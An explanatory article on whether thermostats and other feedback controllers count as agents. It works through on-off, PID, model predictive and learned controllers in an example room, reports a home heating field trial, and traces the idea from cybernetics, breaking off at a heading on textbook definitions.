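# Thermostats and Other Simple Feedback Controllers as Borderline Cases of Agency

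## What a thermostat does and why agency definitions are tested on it

A thermostat holds the temperature of a room near a chosen value by switching a heater on and off. It is the most familiar feedback controller, a machine that measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a target, and acts to shrink the difference. Other examples are the flyball governor, which kept early steam engines at a steady speed, and the cruise control in a car. The pancreas does much the same for blood sugar.

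Thermostats often come up in arguments about agency in philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence. An agent is, roughly, something that acts in pursuit of goals, as people and animals do. A thermostat is simple enough to describe completely, yet it senses its surroundings, has a target and acts to reach it, so it meets many of the definitions of an agent that researchers have proposed. Few people are content to call it one, and researchers still disagree about whether the definitions are too loose or the reluctance is a prejudice.

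### How an on-off thermostat works

The simplest kind, the on-off thermostat, has a sensor that measures the room's temperature, a setpoint (the target value, say 20 °C), and a switch. When the reading falls below a lower limit, the switch turns the heater on at full power. The heater stays on until the reading passes an upper limit, and then the switch turns it off. The room loses heat to the outdoors until it cools to the lower limit, and the cycle starts again.

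The gap between the two limits is the switching band. With a single switching temperature, any small flicker in the reading could turn the heater on or off, and the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* gives this as the reason designers set the two temperatures slightly apart. As a side effect, the heater may be on or off at a temperature inside the band, depending on which limit the room reached last. The thermostat's behavior therefore depends on both the current reading and one bit of memory, which is whether the heater is running.

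Control engineers call the part that determines the action the controller, and the thing it acts on the plant. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, includes both the house and the furnace in the plant, and treats the sensor as part of the thermostat on the wall. On that division, the thermostat is the controller. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as cold weather or an open door, that changes the controlled quantity.

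Negative feedback means measuring the gap between the actual and target values and acting to shrink it. It is called negative because the action opposes the gap. If an electrician wired the switch backwards, so that the heater turned off when the room was cold and on when it was warm, the same parts would drive the temperature to one extreme or the other and keep it there.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how a system can learn from rewards, a policy is the rule that determines what a system does based on what it has sensed. Sutton and Barto note in the *Introduction* to their textbook on the subject that a policy can be as simple as a lookup table or can involve an extensive search. The on-off thermostat's policy is about as short as a policy can be. It turns the heater on when the temperature is below the lower limit, turns it off when the temperature is above the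 upper limit, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

The two vocabularies overlap. In a footnote to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same book, Sutton and Barto explain that they write "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineering terms "controller", "plant" and "control signal" so that a wider audience will understand. Taken literally, that translation would make every controller an agent, including a thermostat. But the same chapter also describes the agent as a learner, which would exclude an on-off thermostat because it doesn't learn.

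### One cycle in an example room

Suppose a room loses 0.2 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and takes 1 kWh of heat to warm by one degree. It has a 6 kW heater. The outdoor temperature is 0 °C and the setpoint is 20 °C. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C.

At an indoor temperature of T degrees the room loses 0.2T kW. Since each kilowatt-hour is worth one degree, the net heat flow in kilowatts is also the rate of change in degrees per hour:

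- heater on: dT/dt = 6 − 0.2T
- heater off: dT/dt = −0.2T

If the heater stayed on permanently, the room would warm to 30 °C, where its heat loss would equal the heater's full 6 kW output. If the heater stayed off, the room would cool to 0 °C. The thermostat keeps the room between these two temperatures by switching the heater on and off.

At 19 °C, with the heater just on, the room loses 3.8 kW and warms by 2.2 degrees an hour. By 21 °C it loses 4.2 kW and warms by only 1.8 degrees an hour. The average is about 2 degrees an hour, so the climb takes about an hour. (The exact time is 5 × ln(11/9), or 1.003 hours. The 5 is the room's time constant in hours, which is its heat capacity divided by its heat loss per degree, and 11 and 9 are the number of degrees below 30 °C at the start and end of the climb.) The heater then switches off, and the room cools at about 4 degrees an hour, returning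 to 19 °C in about half an hour.

The whole cycle lasts about an hour and a half, and the 6 kW heater runs for two thirds of it. Its average output is therefore 4 kW, which equals the heat the room loses at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. The switching produces this average without anyone having entered the figure into the thermostat.

This is a standard way to model the device. The first example of a hybrid automaton in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) is a thermostat with equations of the same form. A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model that combines smooth change (here, the temperature) with sudden jumps (the switch). Henzinger's switching rule is a little looser, because the heater may come on once the temperature drops below 19 degrees and must be on by 18.

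If a cold spell lowers the outdoor temperature to −5 °C, a room at 20 °C loses heat at 5 kW. The heater now takes about 2.0 hours to warm the room from 19 to 21 °C, and the room cools back in about 0.4 hour. The heater therefore runs about five sixths of the time and averages 5 kW. The room still stays between 19 and 21 °C, although the thermostat has no outdoor sensor and its policy hasn't changed.

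A timer that ran the heater two thirds of the time, regardless of the temperature, would also hold the room at an average of 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. In the cold spell, the average would fall to 15 °C with the same timer. Engineers call the timer's method open-loop control, because the result does not affect the action.

The heater can keep the room at most 30 degrees warmer than the outdoors, so when the outdoor temperature is below −11 °C, the room settles below 19 °C even with the heater running continuously. Narrowing the band to 19.5 to 20.5 °C would keep the room closer to the setpoint, but it would shorten the cycle to about 45 minutes and make the heater switch twice as often.

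Strictly speaking, the thermostat holds steady the temperature at its own sensor. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* reports that one of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed on the other side of the wall from the thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, so the heating stays off and the author's study gets very cold.

The example room also leaves out delay. Real heaters and sensors lag, so a good thermostat turns the heater off a little before the temperature reaches the target, as Åström and Murray (2006) point out in *Feedback Systems*. More capable controllers take anticipation much further.

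### The thermostat as a borderline case

We understand everything in the example room, but whether its thermostat is an agent remains an open question. This is typical of a borderline case, which *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) describes as a doubtful case that gives rise to competing verdicts. A man 180 cm in height is a borderline case of "tall", and an elevator is a borderline case of "vehicle". People disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions.

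The thermostat resembles the elevator more than the man. "Tall" depends on one quantity, so the only doubt is where to put the cut-off. For other words, as Égré notes, we can also doubt which features count and how to weigh them. "Agency" seems to be one of these words. The thermostat senses, acts, and has a target, but it doesn't learn, plan, or choose that target. Whether people are inclined to call it an agent will depend on which of these features they care about most, so they can disagree without being mistaken about thermostats.

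More measurement is unlikely to settle whether a thermostat is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which one way of finding out leaves in doubt but another can settle (one can't tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but one can calculate his body mass), from absolute ones, which no inquiry resolves. People who disagree about whether a bacterium is an agent might change their minds if they learned more about its chemistry, but there's not much left to learn about the on-off thermostat. If two people who both understand it disagree about whether it is an agent, they probably mean different things by "agent", which is a large part of why the example is so useful.

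A test of a definition of agency should start with cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as that a person is an agent and a stone is not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts with humans, as perhaps the most prototypical agents, and checks that its method classifies them correctly. A definition that misclassifies the stone or the person has a serious problem. One that classifies both correctly may still draw the line almost anywhere between them, and how it classifies a thermostat shows roughly where. Using a thermostat as the middle case of three is well established. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a rock, a thermostat and a robot.

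A deliberately crude definition illustrates the test. It counts as an agent anything that reliably brings some quantity to the same place from many starting points. The thermostat meets this definition. If the example room starts at 10 °C, it reaches 21 °C in about four hours. If it starts at 28 °C, the heater stays off for about two hours, until the room cools to 19 °C. In both cases the room ends up in the same cycle. But a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley also meets the definition. *The Ground of Optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses such a ball to illustrate how a system can settle into a target region from anywhere within a certain range. A round stone would behave in much the same way, so a definition that excludes stones needs a further condition, perhaps a sensor or a separate part that does the steering, and the test shows that the exclusion depends on that condition.

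It is less clear how to respond when a definition gives an awkward result. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) proposed that a system is an autonomous agent if it is part of an environment that it continually senses and acts on, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. They deliberately tested this definition on extreme cases. An ordinary payroll program didn't qualify, because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, but a thermostat did. They kept the definition anyway, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

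Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reason in the opposite direction. They write that most people would not want to conclude that a thermostat is a true agent, and they take this to show the limits of defining agency by what a system can be observed to do from the outside. They appeal to intuition rather than a survey, and how much that intuition should count is one of the central points of dispute. A counterintuitive verdict is evidence against a definition meant to capture what people already mean by "agent", but we may have to set the intuition aside if the aim is to pick out a class of systems worth studying together.

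### Why the verdict matters, and the four main answers

A definition of agency that is too broad fails to separate agents from other systems. Franklin and Graesser examine an influential textbook definition that counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They observe that this makes every computer program an agent if "environment" means whatever supplies input and receives output. They concede that the class of agents under their own definition is probably "too large to be useful as is" and suggest adding further requirements for particular purposes. Kagan and colleagues raise an ethical concern. They worry that calling systems agents because of their outward performance encourages people to hold those systems responsible, or to grant them moral standing, without good grounds.

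A definition can also err by excluding too much. A condition added to rule out thermostats may also rule out systems that reliably push the world towards a goal. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would adapt its behavior if its actions had different effects. An existing thermostat wouldn't, so it fails. For the same reason, a trained reinforcement learning policy that no longer changes will generally fail too, however skilled it is, unless the training process is counted as part of the system. *Defining optimization*, a statement of research aims, explains that this kind of gap matters for AI safety because the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to optimize their surroundings strongly, and researchers have no accepted formal definition of a system that does so.

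Whether a thermostat counts as an agent also depends partly on the purpose of the inquiry. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) concerns the deliberate weighing of options that matters for free will, and it excludes the thermostat as agent-like only in a broad and metaphorical sense. An engineer who wants to know what will counteract the change in temperature when someone opens a window has good reason to include it.

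Researchers have given four main answers:

- The thermostat is an agent of the simplest, degenerate kind, as in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), which calls it the classic example of a simple agent.
- It falls below a threshold that every agent must pass, as in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), where it fails an "agenthood minimum".
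- Agency comes in degrees, and the thermostat sits near the bottom of a continuum that has no sharp line across it.
- The verdict depends on which description of the thermostat works best, an idea that goes back to Dennett and that leaves the device, in Orseau and colleagues' phrase, "on the knife edge", since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple ways to describe it.

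## Controllers from the on-off switch to model predictive control

The on-off thermostat is the simplest of a large family of controllers. Engineers can give it a heater with adjustable power, a running total of past errors, a second sensor, a way to correct its own settings, or a planner. Anyone who takes a position on whether the thermostat is an agent also needs a position on these more complex controllers. The example room is simple enough that we can work out what each addition does.

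In the formulas below, T is the room temperature in °C, u is the heater's power in kilowatts, and e = 20 − T is the error, which is positive when the room is too cold. The on-off law sets u to 6 when T is below 19 and to 0 when T is above 21, and otherwise leaves u unchanged. When it is 0 °C outside, the room needs 4 kW. The heater supplies this only on average, by switching between 0 and 6 kW, so the temperature never settles.

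### Proportional control

A proportional controller needs a heater that can run at any power between 0 and 6 kW. It sets the power in proportion to the error. With a gain of 2 kW per degree, the law is

- u = 2e, within the heater's limits.

The heater runs at full power below 17 °C, gradually reduces its power as the room warms, and stops at 20 °C. It no longer cycles on and off. The thermostat also loses its one bit of memory, because the current reading alone now determines the power.

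The room settles where the heater's output equals the heat loss, so 2(20 − T) = 0.2T and T = 18.2 °C. If the outdoor temperature falls to −5 °C, the room settles at 17.7 °C. This steady offset below 20 °C is built into the control law, because at 20 °C the error is zero and the heater produces no heat.

A higher gain shrinks the offset. At 10 kW per degree, the example room would settle at 19.6 °C. But real rooms and heaters respond with a delay, so a high gain makes the temperature swing. Åström and Murray simulate a process with three lags in a row. At gains of 1, 2 and 5, it settles short of a new setpoint by 50, 33 and 17% of the setpoint change, and it oscillates more as the gain rises. At a gain of 8 it becomes unstable. If the gain were infinite, the proportional law would become an on-off switch with no switching band.

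Another remedy is to add a constant. With u = 2e + 4, the room settles at exactly 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, because the constant supplies the 4 kW and the error can fall to zero. At −5 °C outside, the room settles at 19.5 °C. To bring it back to 20 °C, someone has to change the constant to 5. Operators of early industrial controllers made this adjustment by hand.

### Integral and derivative action

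Integral action makes the adjustment automatically. The controller keeps a running total of the error over time and adds heat in proportion to the total:

- u = 2e + 1 × (accumulated error in degree-hours).

While the room is too cold, the total grows and the heater's power rises with it. When the room settles at 20 °C, the total is 4 degree-hours, which sets the heater's power at 4 kW. If the outdoor temperature then drops suddenly to −5 °C, the room cools by about 0.34 degrees over the next hour. After about five hours it is back within 0.05 degrees of the setpoint, and the total has risen to 5 degree-hours. The total ends up matching the heat loss, whether or not that counts as representing the weather.

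Åström and Murray give a short general proof that the offset must vanish. Suppose that the heater's power and the error both settle at constant values. If the error were not zero, its running total would keep growing and the power would keep changing, which contradicts the assumption. The proof holds whatever equation describes the room, as long as a steady state exists.

When it is −15 °C outside, the example room can't get above 15 °C even with the heater at full power. The total then grows by at least 5 degree-hours every hour, even though the heater can't produce any more heat. When the weather improves, the heater keeps running well past 20 °C until a long period of overheating has cancelled the surplus. Engineers call this windup, and they usually prevent it by stopping the total from growing while the heater is at its limit.

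Derivative action responds to how fast the error is changing. Together with the proportional term it amounts to

- u = 2(e + T_d × de/dt),

where T_d is a time chosen by the designer. The expression in brackets is the error that the room would have T_d hours from now if the present trend continued in a straight line. Say the room is at 18 °C and warming by 2 degrees an hour, and T_d is half an hour. The extrapolated error is 1 degree instead of 2, so the heater runs at 2 kW instead of 4. This early easing-off is useful when heat takes time to reach the sensor.

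A controller with all three terms (proportional, integral and derivative) is called a PID controller. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in the refining, chemical and paper industries, in which 97% used PID feedback. Engineers often leave out the derivative term because it amplifies measurement noise. Åström and Murray also cite a survey of more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4% of the controllers had only the proportional and integral terms.

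### An outdoor sensor and settings that change

All the laws so far wait for the room to get too cold before they add heat. With an outdoor sensor, a controller can respond to the weather directly, which engineers call feedforward:

- u = 0.2(20 − T_out) + 2e.

The first term is the heat the room loses at 20 °C when the outdoor temperature is T_out. When T_out drops from 0 to −5 °C, the heater goes from 4 to 5 kW at once, and the room stays at 20 °C instead of dipping as it does under integral action.

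Feedforward requires the designer to know the room's heat loss, here 0.2 kW per degree. Suppose a badly fitting window raises the true heat loss to 0.25 kW per degree. With feedforward alone and 0 °C outside, the room would settle at 16 °C. Adding the proportional term brings it back to 19.6 °C, still below the setpoint. Åström and Murray object for the same reason to calculating the constant in the proportional law from the setpoint, since this takes exact knowledge of how the plant responds to a steady input, which engineers usually lack.

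An adaptive controller can correct its figure for heat loss while it runs. In the room with the bad window, it could wait until the temperatures are steady, then divide the heater's power (4.89 kW) by the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures (19.56 degrees) to get 0.25 kW per degree. With that number in place of 0.2, the room settles at 20 °C, and the heater also responds correctly to the next change in the weather.

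Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, formalize the difference between fixed and adaptive control. If we ignore delays, a fixed controller computes its action as u = π(I; θ), where I is the information it has and θ is its fixed settings. In an adaptive controller, θ changes over time according to dθ/dt = Φ(θ, I), so the same reading can lead to a different action later.

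This line is hard to draw sharply, because the running total in integral action also changes with experience and makes the same reading lead to different actions. Mathematically, the running total and the controller's settings are both internal quantities that follow an equation, and Eslami and Yu include memory and settings together in the full state of the system. Whether a controller has changed its policy or only updated its memory depends partly on which quantities the designer counts as settings.

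### Model predictive control

Suppose the occupants let the room fall to 16 °C overnight and want it at 20 °C by 7:00. If a timer raises an ordinary thermostat's setpoint at 7:00, the room doesn't reach 20 °C until about 8:41, because warming it from 16 °C at full power takes 5 × ln(14/10), or about 1.7 hours.

Model predictive control (MPC) works out when to start. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, define it as control that solves an optimization problem at every time step, starting from the plant's current state. The general problem is to choose a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) that minimizes

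- V = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + V_f(x_N).

Here x_k is the predicted state after k steps, ℓ is the cost of one step, and V_f is the cost of the plan's final state. N is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan.

For the example room, let each step last one minute (h = 1/60 of an hour) and let the plan cover six hours, so N is 360. The state is the room temperature, and the problem becomes:

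- **cost:** h × (u₀ + u₁ + … + u₃₅₉), which is the energy used, in kilowatt-hours
- **model:** T_(k+1) = T_k + h × (u_k − 0.2(T_k − F_k)), where F_k is the forecast outdoor temperature and T₀ is the current reading
- **heater limits:** u_k is between 0 and 6
- **comfort limits:** T_k is at least 16 before 7:00 and at least 20 from 7:00 on.

When it is 0 °C outside, the plan that uses the least energy is to hold the room at 16 °C with 3.2 kW until 5:19, run the heater at full power until 7:00, and then hold 20 °C with 4 kW. Starting the warm-up an hour earlier would also meet the limits, but it would use 0.8 kWh more because a warmer room loses more heat.

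The controller carries out only the first minute of this plan. It then takes a new reading, fetches the latest forecast and solves the problem again. If the forecast drops to −5 °C during the night, heating at full power will take 2.9 hours, and the controller moves the start to 4:04, even though no one wrote a rule for cold nights.

The result depends on the horizon. If the plan covered only one hour, the 7:00 limit would enter the calculation at 6:00, too late for any sequence of powers to meet it. Designers often replace such a limit with a heavy penalty for missing it, so that the problem always has a solution. With that penalty, the heater would start at 6:00 and the room would be at 18.5 °C at 7:00.

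### Explicit MPC

Rawlings and colleagues call solving the problem online "not an essential difference" between MPC and conventional control, even though the planning seems to set MPC apart from the earlier laws. MPC arrives at a particular action for any given state, so one could in principle calculate the action for every state beforehand, store the results in a table, and do no planning at run time.

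In the example room this is easy. With 0 °C outside and t hours to go until 7:00, the heater must run at full power if the room is at or below 30 − 10 × e^(0.2t) degrees, where e is here the base of natural logarithms. A few values are enough to show the pattern:

| Hours until 7:00 | Full power at or below |
|---|---|
| 1.68 | 16.0 °C |
| 1.5 | 16.5 °C |
| 1.0 | 17.8 °C |
| 0.5 | 18.9 °C |
| 0 | 20.0 °C |

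A device with a clock, a thermometer and a finer version of this table would start heating at 5:19, as the planner does. To work in other weather, it would also need the outdoor forecast as an input and a larger table.

Engineers call this explicit MPC, and Bemporad, Heemels and Lazar (2010) review its theory in *On the Synthesis of Piecewise Affine Control Laws*. If the model and the limits are linear and the cost function is linear or quadratic, the possible states divide into regions with flat boundaries. Inside each region the action is a fixed multiple of the measured quantities plus a constant, so each region in effect has its own proportional controller. The paper describes the law as "essentially a lookup table of linear feedback gains". At run time the controller only has to find which region the current state is in and apply that region's formula. A purpose-built chip with about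 20,000 logic gates can do this in around a millionth of a second.

These tables are practical but can be large. *Self-tunable approximated explicit MPC* (2024) describes a table with 1,680 regions for a laboratory heat exchanger. The number of regions grows so quickly with the number of constraints that, according to *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020), the method suits only small problems with short horizons. For larger problems, planning at run time is the only practical way to get the same actions, because it handles one state at a time and doesn't need the full table.

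The table also matches the planner only for the problem that the designer solved. If electricity becomes cheaper at night, the planner needs the new prices in its cost function, while the table has to be recalculated unless price was already one of its inputs.

### A learned policy, then frozen

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar table by trial and error. A designer would simulate the example room many times, let the program try heater settings, and give it a reward after each step, such as a small penalty for energy used and a large one for a cold room after 7:00. In Q-learning, a common method, the program stores an estimate Q(x, u) of the total future reward for taking action u in state x. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

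- Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α[r + γ max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u)].

The reward is r, the next state is x′, and the maximum is over the actions u′ available in x′. The step size α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is to choose the action with the highest estimate. After enough training in the example room, the policy would be full power below roughly the temperatures in the table above.

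Freezing the policy stops the adjustments and leaves a fixed rule from readings to actions. At run time, this rule works much as explicit MPC does. The policy's rule came from practice in a simulator and explicit MPC's from solving equations, but an engineer who had only the two stored tables might be unable to tell which method produced each.

Training in a simulator is common because trial and error in an occupied house can make the occupants cold. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) lists four earlier trials of reinforcement learning in residential buildings, and in three of them the researchers first trained the policy in a simulator.

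### A trial in an occupied house

Mulayim and colleagues tested MPC in a 208 m² detached house from the 1920s in West Lafayette, Indiana. An electric heat pump heats the house, with electric resistance heaters as backup. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6:00 and 20 °C for the rest of the day.

The controller planned 24 hours ahead in one-hour steps and replanned every hour, using forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine. Its model was an equation much like the example room's, with extra terms for heat stored in the building and heat from the sun, the occupants and their appliances. The researchers fitted the model to past data from the house, which gave a heat capacity of 6.5 kWh per degree, and then left it fixed. The cost function added the cost of electricity at $0.15 per kWh, a charge of $0.80 per kW on the day's highest power, and a penalty for every degree-hour away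 from the desired temperature.

In the baseline, the same heat pump followed the occupants' chosen setpoints without a planner, which is a more demanding comparison than an on-off thermostat. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024), an earlier account of the MPC test, explains that the manufacturer keeps its control system secret but that such heat pumps typically use PID loops inside a set of if-then rules. MPC sent a new setpoint to the thermostat each hour, and the manufacturer's controller still ran the heat pump.

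The researchers alternated between MPC and the baseline during the winter of 2022–23 and kept 23 days of MPC and 65 days of baseline for analysis. After they adjusted for outdoor temperature, MPC used 18.1% less energy (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9%). Part of this saving came from a cooler house, which averaged 19.1 °C under MPC and 19.9 °C under the baseline. They removed that effect by adjusting instead for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which gave a saving of 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2%). By a standard comfort formula, 9.9% of people would have been dissatisfied with the temperature under MPC and 7.3% under the baseline, both within the 10% that practitioners usually accept.

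Two winters later, the team ran a reinforcement learning controller in the same house for a month, and it updated its model and cost function every night. It saved 20.9%, or 8.0% with the second adjustment, but kept the house at 18.3 °C on average, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Like the MPC controller, it planned 24 hours ahead with a model of the same form, and Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between MPC and this kind of reinforcement learning "blurry".

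This trial covered only one house, and the confidence intervals are wide, but the saving of 11.3% is good evidence that planning can improve on ordinary feedback. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) cites a residential trial that found larger savings, of 26 to 49% in heating and cooling energy against an on-off baseline. Trials in part of a building deserve more suspicion because a room kept cooler draws heat from its neighbors, as Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) point out in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. In their simulated example, an apparent saving of 18% in one zone is only about 1.5% for the whole building. Of 80 published field trials in commercial buildings, only 34 controlled the whole building. The Indiana trial avoids this problem because it covered an entire detached house.

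### Memory, prediction, planning and learning

In the series from the on-off switch to MPC, a later controller can lack something an earlier one has. The on-off thermostat has a bit of memory that the proportional controller lacks. Integral action adds memory but, as Åström and Murray note, no prediction. Derivative action adds a prediction, but the controller doesn't compare different courses of action.

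A controller can also learn without planning. For example, if the room reaches 20 °C late, a thermostat with a self-correcting timer starts the heating earlier the next day by the same amount. On the first morning, the heating starts at 7:00 and the room reaches 20 °C 1 hour 41 minutes late. On the second, the heating starts at 5:19 and the room is warm on time. The timer has learned the right start time without a model of the room.

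MPC with a fixed model handles a change in the weather better than the self-correcting timer but handles a change in the room worse, so neither is simply the more advanced controller. On the first night at −5 °C, MPC starts at 4:04 and is on time, while the timer starts at 5:19 and is more than an hour late. If instead the weather stays at 0 °C and the bad window raises the heat loss to 0.25 kW per degree, warming the room takes 2 hours 46 minutes. MPC still uses the old figure, so it starts at 5:19 and reaches 20 °C at 8:05 every morning until someone corrects the model. The timer does the same on the first morning, but the next day it starts at 4:14 and is on time.

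Model predictive control (MPC) can also be used with on-off heating. *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies MPC to a room whose heater can only be on or off, using it to determine when the heater switches. In *Model Predictive Control of Discrete-Continuous Energy Systems via Generalized Disjunctive Programming* (2020), an on-off thermostat with a switching band still controls the heater, and MPC determines the thermostat's setpoint.

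The table below lists what each controller does while running. "Memory" means that the controller stores something from earlier readings, apart from its fixed settings.

| Controller | Memory | Prediction | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | one bit | no | no | no |
| Proportional | no | no | no | no |
| Proportional and integral | accumulated error | no | no | no |
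| Proportional and derivative | recent trend | straight line | no | no |
| Self-correcting timer | start time | no | no | yes |
| MPC with a fixed model | no | from the model | yes | no |
| Explicit MPC | no | no | no | no |
| Frozen learned policy | no | no | no | no |

The entries for MPC assume that the sensors measure everything the model needs. Rawlings and colleagues say this is rare in practice. A controller that has to estimate the missing quantities from past readings also needs memory.

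Explicit MPC and the frozen policy have the same entries as the proportional controller, although they would warm the room by 7:00 and a proportional controller that got its new setpoint at 7:00 would not. All the prediction, planning or learning behind them happened before they were switched on. A controller's behavior is therefore a poor guide to what it is computing at the time.

Eslami and Yu rank controllers on a single five-level scale by what they can change while running. At the first level everything is fixed. The second adds memory and adaptation, the third a choice between strategies, the fourth changes to how the parts of the controller connect, and the fifth changes to the goal. Each level includes the ones below it. The scale works well for describing how much freedom a designer has granted, but actual controllers can skip levels. The MPC in the Indiana house never updated its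 model, which would be a second-level ability, yet it changed its own cost function, which belongs on the fifth level. Every 12 hours it reset the weight on discomfort, choosing the lowest value predicted to keep dissatisfaction below 10% and then scaling it up for the day or down for the night.

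## The view that goal-directed feedback is enough for agency

The simplest case for calling a thermostat an agent is that it has a goal and uses feedback to pursue it. This argument descends from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which argued that purpose is a useful scientific concept and that some machines have purposes of their own. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. It helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

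The 1943 paper is about purpose and doesn't use the word "agent". AI textbook writers introduced that word half a century later, when they reached much the same conclusion through different reasoning.

### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe an object only by its output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning the outside events that change it. They deliberately leave out its internal structure. Behavior, in their sense, is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, and four questions divide it into classes:

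- Does the object supply the energy for its output? If so, its behavior is active. A thrown object is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the energy it controls stays outside it.
- Can an observer interpret the behavior as directed to a goal? If so, it is purposeful. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition, so it has no purpose in this sense.
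- Does the remaining error steer the behavior while it is under way? If so, it is teleological, which for these authors means controlled by negative feedback. A snake's strike doesn't qualify, because it is too fast for the snake to correct.
- Does the object extrapolate? A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it.

"Teleology" had a bad reputation because it seemed to make a future goal the cause of present behavior. The 1943 definition avoids this because the error that drives the behavior is already present when the behavior occurs. The definition also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to propose that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Patients with damage to this part of the brain swing more and more widely around their target when they carry a glass of water to their mouths, as a machine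 does when it overcorrects.

The paper never mentions a thermostat, and classifying one takes some care. The switch on the wall controls heat that never passes through it, much like the soaring bird, so the switch alone is passive and fails the first test. Including the heater may not change this. An electric heater's heat comes directly from the incoming current, so on a strict reading it is passive too. A furnace with its own oil tank is clearly active. The paper's example of a purposeful machine, a target-seeking torpedo, avoids the problem because it carries its fuel.

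The heating system's behavior is purposeful because we can interpret it as directed toward a room temperature of 20 °C, and teleological because the difference between the actual temperature and that target controls the heater. An on-off thermostat doesn't extrapolate, so it belongs in the same class as the amoeba. Adding derivative action would let it extrapolate and put it in the cat's class. An open-loop timer uses no feedback, so its behavior is at best purposeful but not teleological.

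Other cyberneticists cared less about energy. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described the problem as one of signals in closed paths, to which energy was "immaterial". On that view, the wall switch and its wiring already have the important feature, a closed path for signals.

### Ashby's homeostat and Powers's controlled perceptions

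In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could change its own feedback settings to regain stability. *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes its four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position set the current the unit sent to the others. If a magnet swung too far from the center, a stepping switch changed that unit's settings to another set of random values, and kept changing them until the magnets settled. Each switch had 25 positions, so the machine had 390,625 possible combinations of settings.

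A thermostat built on this principle could correct for being wired backwards, which an ordinary one can't do. Suppose it reverses its rule whenever the example room leaves the range from 15 to 25 °C. If it is wired backwards and the heater is off at 20 °C, the room cools to 15 °C in about 1.4 hours. The thermostat then reverses its rule, the heater comes on, and the room is back at 19 °C about an hour and a half later. Both thermostats count as teleological in the 1943 sense, so the classification doesn't distinguish between having a working feedback loop and being able to find one.

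The psychologist William Powers accepted that feedback explains purpose but thought that Wiener had led a generation of scientists to look for purpose in the wrong place. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argued that control systems control what they sense rather than what they do. In a cold spell, the example room's heater puts out more heat, while the sensor's reading stays inside the switching band. If a lamp beside the thermostat makes it read 3 degrees too warm, the room cools to between 16 and 18 °C, but the reading again stays inside the band.

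Powers's second point counts against treating the thermostat as an agent. Every control system compares its input with a reference signal, which for a thermostat is the setpoint. Engineers' diagrams show this signal as an input because a person sets it from outside. In an organism, processes inside the body set it, and Powers calls such an internal reference signal a purpose. A thermostat controls its perception as an animal does, but it has no purpose in this sense because the building's occupant chooses the setpoint.

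He also rejected the complaint that cybernetics describes people by analogy with machines. The engineers who built the first of these controllers were replacing human operators, so they had to study how an operator perceives, compares and acts. In his view, the machine is modeled on the organism. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* has since defended the same view that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs.

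### The textbook definitions

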